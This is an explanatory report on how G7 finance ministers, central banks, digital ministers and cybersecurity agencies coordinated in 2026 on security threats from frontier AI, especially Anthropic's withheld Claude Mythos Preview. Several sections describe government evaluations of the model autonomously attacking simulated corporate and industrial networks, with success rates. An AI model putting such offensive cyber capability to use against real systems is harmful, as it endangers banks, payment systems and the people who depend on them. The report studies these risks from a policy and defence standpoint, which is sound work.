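# How G7 governments and finance ministries coordinate on security threats from frontier AI

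## How the G7 divides finance, digital policy and cybersecurity

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal partnership of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the European Union also takes part. In 2026 its members faced a security problem that no single ministry covers. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, had become good at finding software flaws. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at this that the company withheld it from public release. Cybersecurity agencies would ordinarily handle such a problem, but finance ministers and central bank governors also took it up because banks and payment systems run on much the same software as other organizations.

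Six countries held the first summit in 1975 at Rambouillet, in France, after the first oil crisis. Canada joined the following year, and the European Commission began to attend in 1977. The group has no founding treaty. The French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025) says it has no legal existence or permanent secretariat, and Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7* adds that it operates by consensus. G7 commitments are therefore only political, and no court can enforce them. A government must pass a law, issue a regulation or spend money at home to give them legal force. The G7 has had some of its most lasting effects by founding other bodies, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force's network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to the G7 finance communiqué of May 2026.

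The G7 has a presidency instead of a secretariat. The presidency passes each January to another of the seven member states, and never to the EU. The presiding government sets the year's priorities, hosts the summit, organises the meetings and decides which outsiders to invite. France holds the presidency in 2026, and the Bundesbank's *Group of Seven (G7)* lists the United States for 2027 and the United Kingdom for 2028. A project that starts late in one presidency's year depends on the next presidency to continue it.

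### How a text reaches the leaders

France divided the work of its G7 presidency among seven ministerial tracks, each a year-long series of meetings among the ministers in one field and the officials who prepare their work. Finance and digital affairs have separate tracks, and the other five cover trade, development, the environment, foreign policy and internal security. Almost 60 working groups operate alongside the tracks.

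Drafting starts with these experts. In the finance track, their work goes up to the deputies, senior officials who act for the ministers and governors. The Bundesbank explained during Germany's 2022 presidency that the deputies' meetings prepare those of the ministers and governors. The German programme for that year also mentions confidential meetings of the "deputies' deputies". Ministers then approve a text in their own name, and part of it may go on to the leaders. *France's G7 Presidency* (2026), from the French Finance Ministry, presented the May meeting of finance ministers as a key step towards the economic and financial decisions that leaders would take up in June. The leaders' own advisers, known as sherpas, negotiate the summit's final declaration.

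Every stage needs consensus, so a single member can narrow a passage or keep it out of the text. When the digital ministers met in Paris in May 2026, the energy impact of AI was a sticking point with the United States. The ministers kept the subject in the text but addressed only energy consumption, Dawn reported in *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*.

Drafting can also be slow. In May 2025 the G7's national cybersecurity agencies endorsed a "food for thought" paper on a software bill of materials for AI, an inventory of the components inside an AI system (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Chairs' statement on G7 Cybersecurity Working Group meeting*, 2025). The finished list of minimum elements came out a year later, in mid-May 2026. Finance ministers can move faster. In March 2026, when a crisis disrupted the French programme, they issued two communiqués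 within three weeks, the second jointly with energy ministers and central bank governors.

### Four groups with a part in AI and cybersecurity

| Group | Members | Whom it serves | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance track | Finance ministers, central bank governors and their deputies | The leaders | Communiqués, tasks for expert groups, requests to international financial bodies |
| Digital track | Digital and technology ministers | The leaders | Declarations, shared definitions, voluntary tools and reporting schemes |
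| Cyber Expert Group | Officials from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors | Finance ministers and central bank governors | Guidance for the financial sector, crisis exercises |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | Heads of national cybersecurity agencies | The yearly presidency; digital ministers also draw on its work | Threat analysis, common technical guidance |

The finance track is the oldest part of the G7, and the French Treasury calls it the group's "historical heart" in *France's G7 Presidency in 2026*. The European Central Bank, the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also attend its meetings. The May 2026 meeting in Paris included the heads of the World Bank, the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across the G20 membership. Ministers can therefore pass a question to bodies with many more members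 than the G7.

AI-driven cyberattacks were not prominent in the track's plans for the year. France's three priorities were global economic imbalances, partnerships with developing countries and balanced growth. AI appeared under balanced growth, as a question about competition in the AI sector, alongside a general aim of anticipating the effects of new technologies.

Digital ministers deal with AI as a technology and an industry, and security is one item on a broad agenda. The G7 digital ministers' declaration of 29 May 2026 covers secure AI alongside adoption by small firms, the energy use of data centres and the protection of children online. The ministers have also produced a common vocabulary for degrees of AI openness and a tool that small firms can use to assess their own readiness. They back the Hiroshima AI Process, a 2023 G7 initiative under which companies voluntarily report how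 they handle AI risks. Here too, officials do the preparatory work. Under Italy's presidency, a Digital and Technology Working Group did the groundwork for the ministers' joint statement, according to an Italian government account reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024). In France, a single ministry covers the economy, finance and digital affairs, and it presented the priorities of both tracks together in February 2026. The finance and digital ministers still met separately, ten days apart, and issued separate texts.

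The two expert bodies have similar names, but the Cyber Expert Group is the one that works on finance. The Bank of England and the US Treasury have co-chaired it since it began in 2015, according to the Bundesbank's *G7 Cyber Expert Group*. It usually meets five times a year, talks regularly with the financial industry and reports to the finance ministers and central bank governors. In November 2021 Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, endorsed renewing its mandate, according to a US Treasury readout of her virtual meeting with G7 colleagues (2021). The Bundesbank now describes that mandate as permanent. The group publishes recommendations for financial firms and authorities and runs exercises. The US Treasury reported that the latest exercise simulated a large cyberattack across all G7 jurisdictions.

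The Cybersecurity Working Group is newer than the Cyber Expert Group and covers the whole economy. Italy proposed it in 2024, and it first met in Rome that May. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, took the chair on 1 January 2026. According to ANSSI's *The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group*, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies meet under the authority of the annual presidency, share threat analyses, work on common guidelines and keep in touch with industry. The agencies have no standing duty to report to digital ministers comparable to the Cyber Expert Group's duty to finance ministers, although the digital ministers acknowledged in May 2026 that the agencies' work had informed their discussions on AI.

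This arrangement gives finance ministries a permanent channel for cyber questions, which the United States always co-chairs. In 2027 the United States will also preside over the G7, including the Cybersecurity Working Group. None of the four groups can order a bank to repair its systems or a developer to open a model for inspection. Members can order this only within their own countries, and only if their laws allow it.

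### Joint statements and chair's statements

Whether a G7 text commits every member depends on who issued it. All members agree to a joint statement, and a communiqué is one form of joint statement. The finance ministers and governors issued a joint statement on 19 May 2026. A chair's statement comes from the presidency alone and does not commit the other members. When the same ministers and governors met in Washington on 16 April 2026, the French presidency published a press release describing their discussion, which the G7 Research Group (2026) has archived. The Cybersecurity Working Group has used both forms. Two Canadian co-chairs signed the account of its May 2025 meeting, but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued its text the following spring as a declaration of the group.

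Leaders have long used chair's texts as well. *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?* (Koch 2017) lists five consecutive summits, from 2002 to 2006, at which the host summarised the discussion. At other summits, the leaders' representatives negotiated a declaration, often until a few hours before its release.

The 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, produced both joint statements and a chair's summary. The Logic reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney asked the other leaders for short joint statements on specific subjects because disagreement over Russia's war in Ukraine could have derailed one long communiqué. His chair's summary covered Ukraine. Euronews (2026) described that summary as an alternative the host turned to after President Trump left early, and contrasted it with the nine joint statements that leaders agreed at Evian in June 2026. A Canadian official,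 however, told The Hill Times in *G7 summit wraps without reaching full consensus on Ukraine* that nobody had ever drafted a joint text on Ukraine, because language acceptable to all seven seemed out of reach. The official's account fits better with the seven joint texts that the G7 Research Group counted at Kananaskis. The group also found that all the leaders had agreed to some passages in the chair's summary, so a text's label is a good guide to its status but an imperfect guide to how far the leaders agreed on it.

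The choice of verb also indicates how far ministers endorse a document. In their May 2026 declaration, the digital ministers "support" a common set of principles on child safety but only "note" the French presidency's overview of resource efficiency in the digital sector. Noting a document lets a government sign the joint text without adopting the document as its own.

### From a software flaw to a financial crisis

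A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for instance to steal data or take control of a machine. The software's maker writes a patch to repair the flaw, but each organisation that runs the software remains exposed until it installs the patch.

That opening used to be less dangerous because attackers needed time and expertise to turn a known flaw into a working attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its first confirmed use has shrunk markedly in recent years, with attackers increasingly striking on or before the day of disclosure. The data start in 2018, so frontier models cannot explain the whole trend, but they push it further, because a model that can find flaws and write the code to exploit them replaces scarce human skill.

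In a note written for the IMF but in their own names, the five economists and cyber specialists argue that AI endangers finance mainly by letting attackers use familiar methods faster and against many more targets at once, and less by inventing new kinds of attack. Banks, exchanges and payment systems share operating systems, open-source components and cloud services, so a flaw in a common component exposes all of them together. Many also depend on the same few suppliers, so one company's failure can halt institutions that have no other connection. Supervisors often don't know where all these dependencies lie.

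A hypothetical example shows why this concerns a finance ministry. Suppose each of two banks has a 1 per cent chance of losing its payment system in a given week. If the systems are unrelated, the chance of both failing in the same week is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or one in 10,000. If both banks rent their payment software from one supplier, and every failure starts there and takes down both systems, the chance is one in 100. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examined them one at a time would not see the difference.

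The supplier announces a flaw and issues a patch. Bank A installs it after three days, while Bank B, with older systems to test, needs 20. If attackers take 30 days to build a working attack, both banks will have installed the patch in time. If they take 10, Bank B is still exposed. If a frontier model cuts the work to one day, an attacker can hit both banks before either has installed the patch.

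In the first case, an attack stops only Bank B. On a normal day, Bank B's customers send €100 million to Bank A's customers, who send €90 million the other way. Bank A starts the day with €60 million in cash. Without the incoming €100 million, it still has to pay out €90 million, so it ends up €30 million short even though it patched promptly and its own systems work. It can borrow that amount from other banks or the central bank, and the problem probably spreads no further.

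When both banks go down, €190 million of payments fail. Wages and rents do not arrive, and the people and firms waiting for them miss payments of their own. A central bank loan does not solve this, because the banks also lack a working system. Customers cannot tell a brief fault from a loss of records, and some will move their money as soon as they can. Those who learn which supplier was at fault may also withdraw money from other banks that use it, even if those banks have not been attacked. The operational failure then becomes a problem of liquidity and confidence. Adrian and colleagues list further effects that authorities should rehearse, including strained funding markets and forced asset sales.

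Bank A's shortage also helps explain the case for government action. Other banks get some of the benefit of Bank B's patching, so Bank B has too little reason to pay for as much security as the system needs. Adrian and colleagues argue more generally that private incentives to address cyber risk may be weaker than society needs.

It is uncertain how likely the whole sequence is. The note's precedents are an outage of the euro area's TARGET payment services in February 2025 and a fault in the Bank of England's settlement system in 2023. Both spilled over into core markets, but both were technical failures, not attacks, so they support the later links of the chain, from outage to market disruption, better than the earlier ones. The note also mentions that defenders can use AI to find flaws first and that current models are less effective against custom-built software, both of which could make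 the sequence less likely. But the dependence on common software and suppliers already exists.

### Using a model and testing it

Governments worried about a restricted model may want one of two kinds of access from its developer. Use access lets an organisation run the model on its own systems, for example to find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides this by giving selected organisations Mythos for defensive work. Evaluation access lets a public body test what the model can do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had this access when it tested Mythos Preview against a simulated corporate network in April 2026.

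A government needs use access because it runs tax systems, payment systems and other infrastructure that attackers want to enter, and because it wants the country's banks and their suppliers to find their flaws before others do. The example of the two banks suggests that the supplier should get access first. If only Bank A received the model, it could search its own systems but might have no right to inspect the supplier's code, which contains the dangerous flaw. Giving the supplier access would protect both banks.

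Evaluation access helps ministers decide how urgently banks must patch and how much of a developer's warning to believe. Published scores give them limited help with these decisions. Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, a standard test of cyber skills. As Adrian and colleagues observe, supervisors no longer learn anything useful from a test once a model has solved all of it, and those who rely on such scores or on a developer's own assurances may underestimate what the model can do. Government testers can set harder tasks and study how the model behaves without a human guiding it. Their findings do not fix flaws in a bank's software, and a bank that scans its own code learns little about what an attacker could do with the same model.

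G7 membership does not give a country either kind of access. The model's developer grants both, within any limits its home government sets. For the best-known frontier models, that is the US government.

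## Finance ministers respond to Claude Mythos, April–May 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company spent several weeks using the model to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to the software's developers, and found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted its Glasswing partners to repair important software before similar models became widely available. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the partners that Anthropic named at launch.

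### What the model could do

Much of the early evidence came from Anthropic. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared the model with the company's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, on flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a repeat of the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also obtained a working attack by leaving the model to search overnight. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and the researchers attributed its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, other developers' models will probably acquire the same skill, and withholding one model only gives defenders some time.

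Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of certain findings, which will let others confirm later what the company held. The severity of the flaws was also partly an estimate. Security contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of them, but thousands more had only the model's own rating. According to the company's own count in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June.

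The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

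For a finance ministry, the conditions of the test matter as much as the score. AISI gave the model access to the network and directed it to attack. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had network access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

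The missing alarms could change the result a great deal. If each attempt has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, an attacker who can try five times has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If a bank's security team notices the first failed attempt and shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at 30 per cent or lower. The test also does not show how the model would enter a bank's network or cope with payment software written for a single institution. Its result is probably more worrying for the banks' smaller suppliers, some of which may resemble the test network more closely than a large bank does.

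In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement because each version had only ten attempts. The second simulation, of an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence. The April version had failed it and no other model had passed it, but the newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI was by then building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Until AISI had results from those tests, ministers had no public measurement of how the model performed against active defences, the case that concerned them most.

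### Authorities call in their banks

The first government meeting with banks took place on the day of Anthropic's announcement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank Anthropic had named as a partner, could not attend. Bloomberg's sources said the officials wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions.

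Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the private meeting on television, saying that the bankers were already in town and that Bessent and Powell had gone through the cyber risks with them (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). A Treasury spokesman told reporters that the White House was leading a multi-agency taskforce on AI security and that the Treasury planned more meetings with regulators and institutions (CBS News, *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*).

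Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the whole financial system. The worry could also have been political, because the administration was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. Later reporting supports the financial explanation. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) linked Bessent's concern to the danger of an outage that would leave banks unable to send money, as in the example of the two banks with a common supplier.

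Hassett and Anthropic gave different reasons for withholding the model. Hassett said the company had agreed to delay its public release until officials had worked out what to do. In its announcement, Anthropic cited the need for better safeguards. Of the government's involvement, it said only that it had been in discussions with US officials. Both accounts may be true, but other governments could not tell from them whether the company or Washington would decide when to end the restriction.

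On 10 April, the Bank of Canada discussed Mythos with the Canadian Financial Sector Resiliency Group, which includes the six largest domestic banks (The Star, *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk*, 2026). The finance department also belongs to the group (Narcity, *World must grapple with AI risks*). In Japan, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama, who is also responsible for financial services, confirmed on 22 April that she would meet the country's largest banks about the model (Financial Services Agency of Japan, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026).

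The British response is the best documented. Reuters (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that by 12 April the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury were in talks with the National Cyber Security Centre about weaknesses in critical systems. They used an existing body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. Its members include the chief executives of the eight largest UK banks, four financial infrastructure providers and two insurers, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that the group met on 22 April and declared the sector "prepared" for developments in frontier AI.

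That was partly the banks' judgement of themselves, and the authorities soon spoke more urgently. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury called frontier models a step-change in capability. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they told firms to take active steps on governance, protection, detection and response. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) summarises their warning that current models already exceeded a skilled practitioner's cyber capabilities, and worked faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. British firms had detailed expectations from their own authorities three days before the G7 ministers met in Paris.

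### The spring meetings in Washington

Finance ministers met at the IMF and World Bank spring meetings a week after Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos. The war in the Middle East dominated the formal talks, but Mythos came up throughout the week. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's Managing Director, had warned before the meetings that the world could not protect the international monetary system against massive cyber risks. Her colleague Tobias Adrian urged governments to be "extremely proactive" on cybersecurity rules and readiness to act, according to Capacity's *Finance leaders in Washington issue stark warning on AI cyber threats* (2026).

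Several central bankers were just as worried, though their statements were conditional. The Star's *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite*, a Bloomberg report, collects many of them. Christine Lagarde, President of the European Central Bank, said the model could be very harmful in the wrong hands. Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic may have found a way to break cyber risk wide open. John Williams of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York spoke more generally, saying that AI tools for finding and possibly exploiting flaws had advanced faster than many people had expected. None of the three cited tests by their own institutions in the reported remarks.

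Officials acknowledged that they did not know how far Mythos went beyond the cyber threats they already faced. They were also unsure whether they could treat it like quantum computing, a future threat that regulators were already studying, or needed an entirely new approach. Tiff Macklem, Governor of the Bank of Canada, said on 17 April that no one yet knew the full implications, although he did not regard Mythos as a one-off event. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called Mythos a "test case" for how governments prepare for new technologies, as Lord (2026) reported for The Canadian Press.

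Lack of access explains part of this uncertainty. It was unclear how much Anthropic was telling officials and banks outside the United States, and several European officials planned to press their American counterparts for information that week. The US Treasury was better connected, but a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that its technology team was still seeking access to Mythos. Bessent nevertheless told CNBC on 15 April that everyone was now working in the same direction. The apparent urgency of his meeting with the banks had added to the alarm outside the United States, because officials there knew that American officials were worried but not exactly what they had learned.

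The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors also met on 15 April, according to both Bloomberg and the French Treasury's calendar. Two people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that participants had discussed the need for an international institutional framework to oversee AI, since no country could deal with the risks from Mythos on its own. One of them said there was support for exploring the idea. The account rests on unnamed sources, and nobody described what the framework would do or who would belong to it, so it is evidence only of interest.

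The G7 was a natural place for the discussion because the Financial Stability Board had played a limited role on cyber risks. Bloomberg reported that some of the board's members were reluctant to discuss them openly in a group that includes China. A smaller group can share more information, but it leaves out countries whose banks use the same software.

### What ministers agreed in Paris

The French presidency had made frontier AI part of its programme by the time ministers met again in Paris on 18 and 19 May. The French Treasury's *G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2026) lists the risks from the latest models as one of the presidency's three priorities for financial stability, along with cyber crisis management and extreme weather. The presidency wanted a better common understanding of cyber threats and a framework for coordinating responses to incidents in the financial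 sector. The programme allowed 90 minutes on 18 May for financial stability, new technologies and extreme weather together.

The ministers and governors issued two communiqués, both dated 19 May. The shorter G7 text came out of the second day's meeting, which included consultations with Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea. It covers the world economy, the effects of the Middle East conflict and global imbalances, but does not mention AI. This may be because AI was on the previous day's agenda, not because the partner countries objected to the subject. The four partners are not part of any published commitment on AI.

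The longer G7 text records the meeting of 18 May and has two separate passages on AI. The one on cybersecurity begins with its firmest promise, that the ministers and governors are "committed to take actions" to strengthen their shared capacity to respond. The Cyber Expert Group is to address the management of cyber incidents and carry out broader threat assessments. It "is undertaking" additional efforts to map the cybersecurity risks and opportunities of AI. The tense suggests that ministers were backing work already in progress, though the sentence does not show whether they had ordered it. The group is also to improve information sharing and identify best practices "where appropriate", which lets each authority decide what to share. The text cites recent developments in frontier AI models as the reason, but does not name Anthropic or Mythos.

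Ministers commit to less on other items. They only "note" that a cross-border exercise was completed. In the second passage, on AI in finance more generally, they "welcome" a discussion among officials and financial institutions about opportunities and potential risks, and "appreciate" efforts to monitor how AI is spreading through businesses. This passage also contains the communiqué's only AI-related date, November, when the G7 plans to update a dashboard on AI, possibly with the results of business surveys.

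The two joint statements do not show how far the discussion went beyond the agreed wording. Katayama gave the fullest public account of the wider discussion in press conferences on both evenings.

| Subject | The longer G7 text | Katayama's account |
|---|---|---|
| AI and cyber risk | The Cyber Expert Group maps risks and opportunities | Experts will monitor cyber risks closely |
| Information sharing | Improve it "where appropriate" | Members will promptly share measures against the risks |
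| Further measures | No deadline or specific measure for frontier AI | Members will develop concrete measures before the Evian summit |
| Joint response to attacks | A general commitment to strengthen shared capabilities | She called for a united response, to be settled by Evian |
| Use of restricted models | Nothing | She proposed access for like-minded countries and heard no strong objection |

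At a press conference on 18 May, before the communiqués appeared, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, distinguished her own proposals from what she said the G7 had agreed (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). She had proposed prompt patching, access to frontier models among like-minded countries and a coordinated response to any attack. By her account, the G7 had agreed on monitoring by experts, prompt sharing of countermeasures and further concrete measures in time for the leaders' summit in June. She also named forthcoming models from OpenAI and Google, so she was treating the problem as wider than one company's product.

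Katayama's description was narrower the next evening. In Japan's Financial Services Agency's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026), she reported an agreement to strengthen the exchange of information among experts and to advance the work on best practices, which is close to the published wording. She may have been describing the conversation the first time and following the final text the second. Jiji Press' *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (2026) had reported the promise of concrete measures after the first day, and a second Jiji report, carried in Adnkronos' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026), repeated after the meeting that specific countermeasures would follow before the summit. Jiji is a Japanese agency and may have relied on Katayama's briefings, so its reports are not clearly independent confirmation.

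She told reporters that the most detailed discussion took place at a closed lunch of ministers and governors, held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The official programme listed the subject of the lunch as global imbalances. By her account, the United States gave a very detailed explanation and no country took a particularly negative view of access, though a lack of strong objections is weaker than an agreement. She added that the issue was likely to become very significant and needed more work.

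Katayama also said the American companies had shown they could detect vulnerabilities with a probability above 70 per cent. She gave no source in the published exchange. AISI had reported a 73 per cent success rate for Mythos Preview on expert-level practice tasks. If that was her source, the figure does not mean that the model finds 70 per cent of the flaws in a bank's software.

### Was asking the experts enough?

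The Paris meeting produced little compared with the warnings in April. Ministers had discussed an international framework a month earlier but left it out of both communiqués. They also set no date for the Cyber Expert Group's findings, although one of the communiqués scheduled a workshop on private credit for the second half of 2026 and an event on critical minerals for 10 June.

Some useful measures needed no further study. After its own test, AISI had recommended regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging. The UK authorities had already told firms what to work on. Ministers could have endorsed a similar short list, emphasising faster patching, without knowing how Mythos would perform against a well-defended bank.

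But the experts were better placed than ministers to answer the questions that remained after Washington. Nobody had published a test of the model against defended systems, so a detailed plan might have led banks to spend money on the wrong weaknesses. The Cyber Expert Group could also continue immediately, whereas governments would have had to negotiate before setting up a new body. Caution about sharing information is also reasonable, because a list of unpatched flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and each additional government that holds it increases the risk of a leak. A firm promise of access would have meant little without the consent of Anthropic and the US government.

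These arguments justify giving the analysis to experts, but they do not explain the lack of a deadline. A deadline would have been easy to set and would have let the other members see whether the work was on time. The text also leaves the hardest part to national supervisors, who must check that banks follow the group's guidance. A 3 June letter to Bessent, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), complained that cuts to the number of bank examiners were leaving the US financial system more vulnerable to AI-enabled attacks. The letter concerned American policy, but every G7 member needs enough examiners to ensure that the common guidance leads to repairs at its banks.

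In Paris, Katayama said publicly that she expected the cyber experts and the finance deputies to work intensively over the next month on concrete measures for Evian. The text that all the ministers signed did not include this timetable.

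## Digital ministers and cybersecurity agencies in Paris, May 2026

Two other G7 groups met in Paris after the finance ministers issued their communiqués on 19 May. The Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the national cybersecurity agencies, met on 27 May, and the digital and technology ministers met on 29 May. Each group agreed on a joint text that deals with advanced AI. Neither text mentions banks or the work the finance ministers had just endorsed for their Cyber Expert Group.

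The digital ministers' programme began before the alarm over Mythos. France presented its priorities on 3 February, and officials then prepared the text in four working sessions and three meetings in between, according to the French government's *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026). One of those meetings took place online on 15 April, the day finance ministers discussed Mythos in Washington. The last working session, on 26 and 27 May, overlapped with the cybersecurity agencies' meeting, which was also in Paris.

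### The agencies' advice on software flaws

AI was one of the agencies' four priorities. The others were telecommunications, small and medium-sized firms, and post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting a model or stealing sensitive data from it.

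In the one sentence that comes closest to the concerns about Mythos, the agencies wrote that AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and code generation make software security and "smart, efficient patching" of the most critical flaws more important. They named no model or developer.

Organisations have to prioritise patches because they cannot install them all at once. A patch may disrupt other software, so a bank tests it first. Suppose a bank's team can test and install 50 patches a week, and AI-assisted searches lead its suppliers to release 500 at about the same time. The team needs ten weeks to install them all. If 25 of the patches fix flaws in systems that attackers can reach from the internet, the team can install those first, within a few days.

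Choosing the right 25 is difficult. Security teams often wait for evidence that attackers are using a flaw before treating it as urgent, which may be too late if a model can write a working attack in a day. A flaw in settlement software may also look moderate on a technical scale but still be able to stop payments in several countries. The agencies did not explain how to weigh such effects, which central banks and financial supervisors probably understand better.

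The declaration is firmer about software makers, but only in its passage on small firms. The agencies wrote that governments should ensure that whoever is best able to address a risk has the power and the duty to do so. They therefore expect technology vendors to secure the products that small firms use, so that the burden does not fall on customers with little expertise. The same reasoning applies to a bank that rents its payment software and cannot repair the supplier's code, but the agencies did not extend it to that case.

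They also welcomed two finished documents. ANSSI's *G7* (2026) explains that Germany's and Italy's agencies negotiated the first, a list of minimum elements for a software bill of materials for AI. Canada led the second, a statement on post-quantum encryption. The AI list helps buyers find out whether an AI product contains a flawed component, but it does not help supervisors find out which banks run a flawed payment program.

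None of this is binding. ANSSI's *G7 Cybersecurity Working Group Statement on preparing for a post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026) introduces the Canadian text and describes its recommendations as practical help that does not replace national rules or guidance. The wording on AI is even looser, stating that guidance "can help" reduce risks and that countries "could look to" existing standards. The agencies set no deadline for their AI work beyond a second meeting in the autumn. They described no procedure for telling each other about flaws that AI finds and did not raise access to restricted models.

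The group was more specific in its call to action on post-quantum encryption, which it published on 3 September and all seven national agencies signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *G7 Urges Fast-Track on Quantum-Safe Cybersecurity Rules* reports that the agencies advised organisations to list their cryptographic assets, map their dependencies and draw up a transition plan. The May declaration did not ask organisations for a similar list of software and suppliers, which would help them respond to flaws found by AI.

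### What the digital ministers agreed

The digital ministers had 70 minutes for AI security on 29 May, and the day also covered AI adoption, digital technology's use of resources and the protection of children online. Press reports focused on children and energy. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*, for example, mentions the passage on AI risks only briefly.

In that passage, the G7 ministers recognised that AI systems may have design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors may misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks and develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They called for a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks and for governments to be "equipped with an understanding of advanced AI".

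That last phrase could have led to a discussion of evaluation access, but the ministers did not say how governments would acquire the knowledge. They did not mention restricted models, ask developers to let public bodies test them, or say how a government should respond to an alarming result.

Their most practical commitment concerns comparing risk assessments, which is hard because developers use different methods and thresholds. For example, one company might call a model dangerous once it substantially helps a skilled attacker, while another might do so only once the model can complete an attack alone. A model that substantially helps experts but still needs their direction would cross only the first company's threshold. If both companies had equally capable models of this kind, a minister who read their reports might conclude that the second company's was safer.

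The ministers promised to start discussions on this under the French presidency. The participants would include the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does economic and policy research, and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects public AI institutes. The declaration gives no date for a result. Digital ministers discussed AI security again at an online meeting on 20 October, which led to a chair's statement, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026).

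France had wanted more from the May meeting. In the press kit, the French government observed that international discussions had shifted from AI safety towards innovation since 2024, and it sought strong common language in response. It wanted members to treat AI security as a global common good and to recognise disinformation as one of the dangers. The joint text contains neither point, although it includes plans for expert exchanges on detecting AI-generated content. It is not publicly known who objected. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, said it would be "highly ambitious" to expect very precise action from the United States, but CP24, a Canadian news channel, reported the remark in connection with energy.

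Even the acknowledgements do not mention the financial sector or the finance track, which had published its own passages on AI ten days earlier. The ministers wrote that they had built on other parts of the French presidency, and gave the health and the social and employment groups as examples. They also thanked the Cybersecurity Working Group for informing their discussions on AI.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

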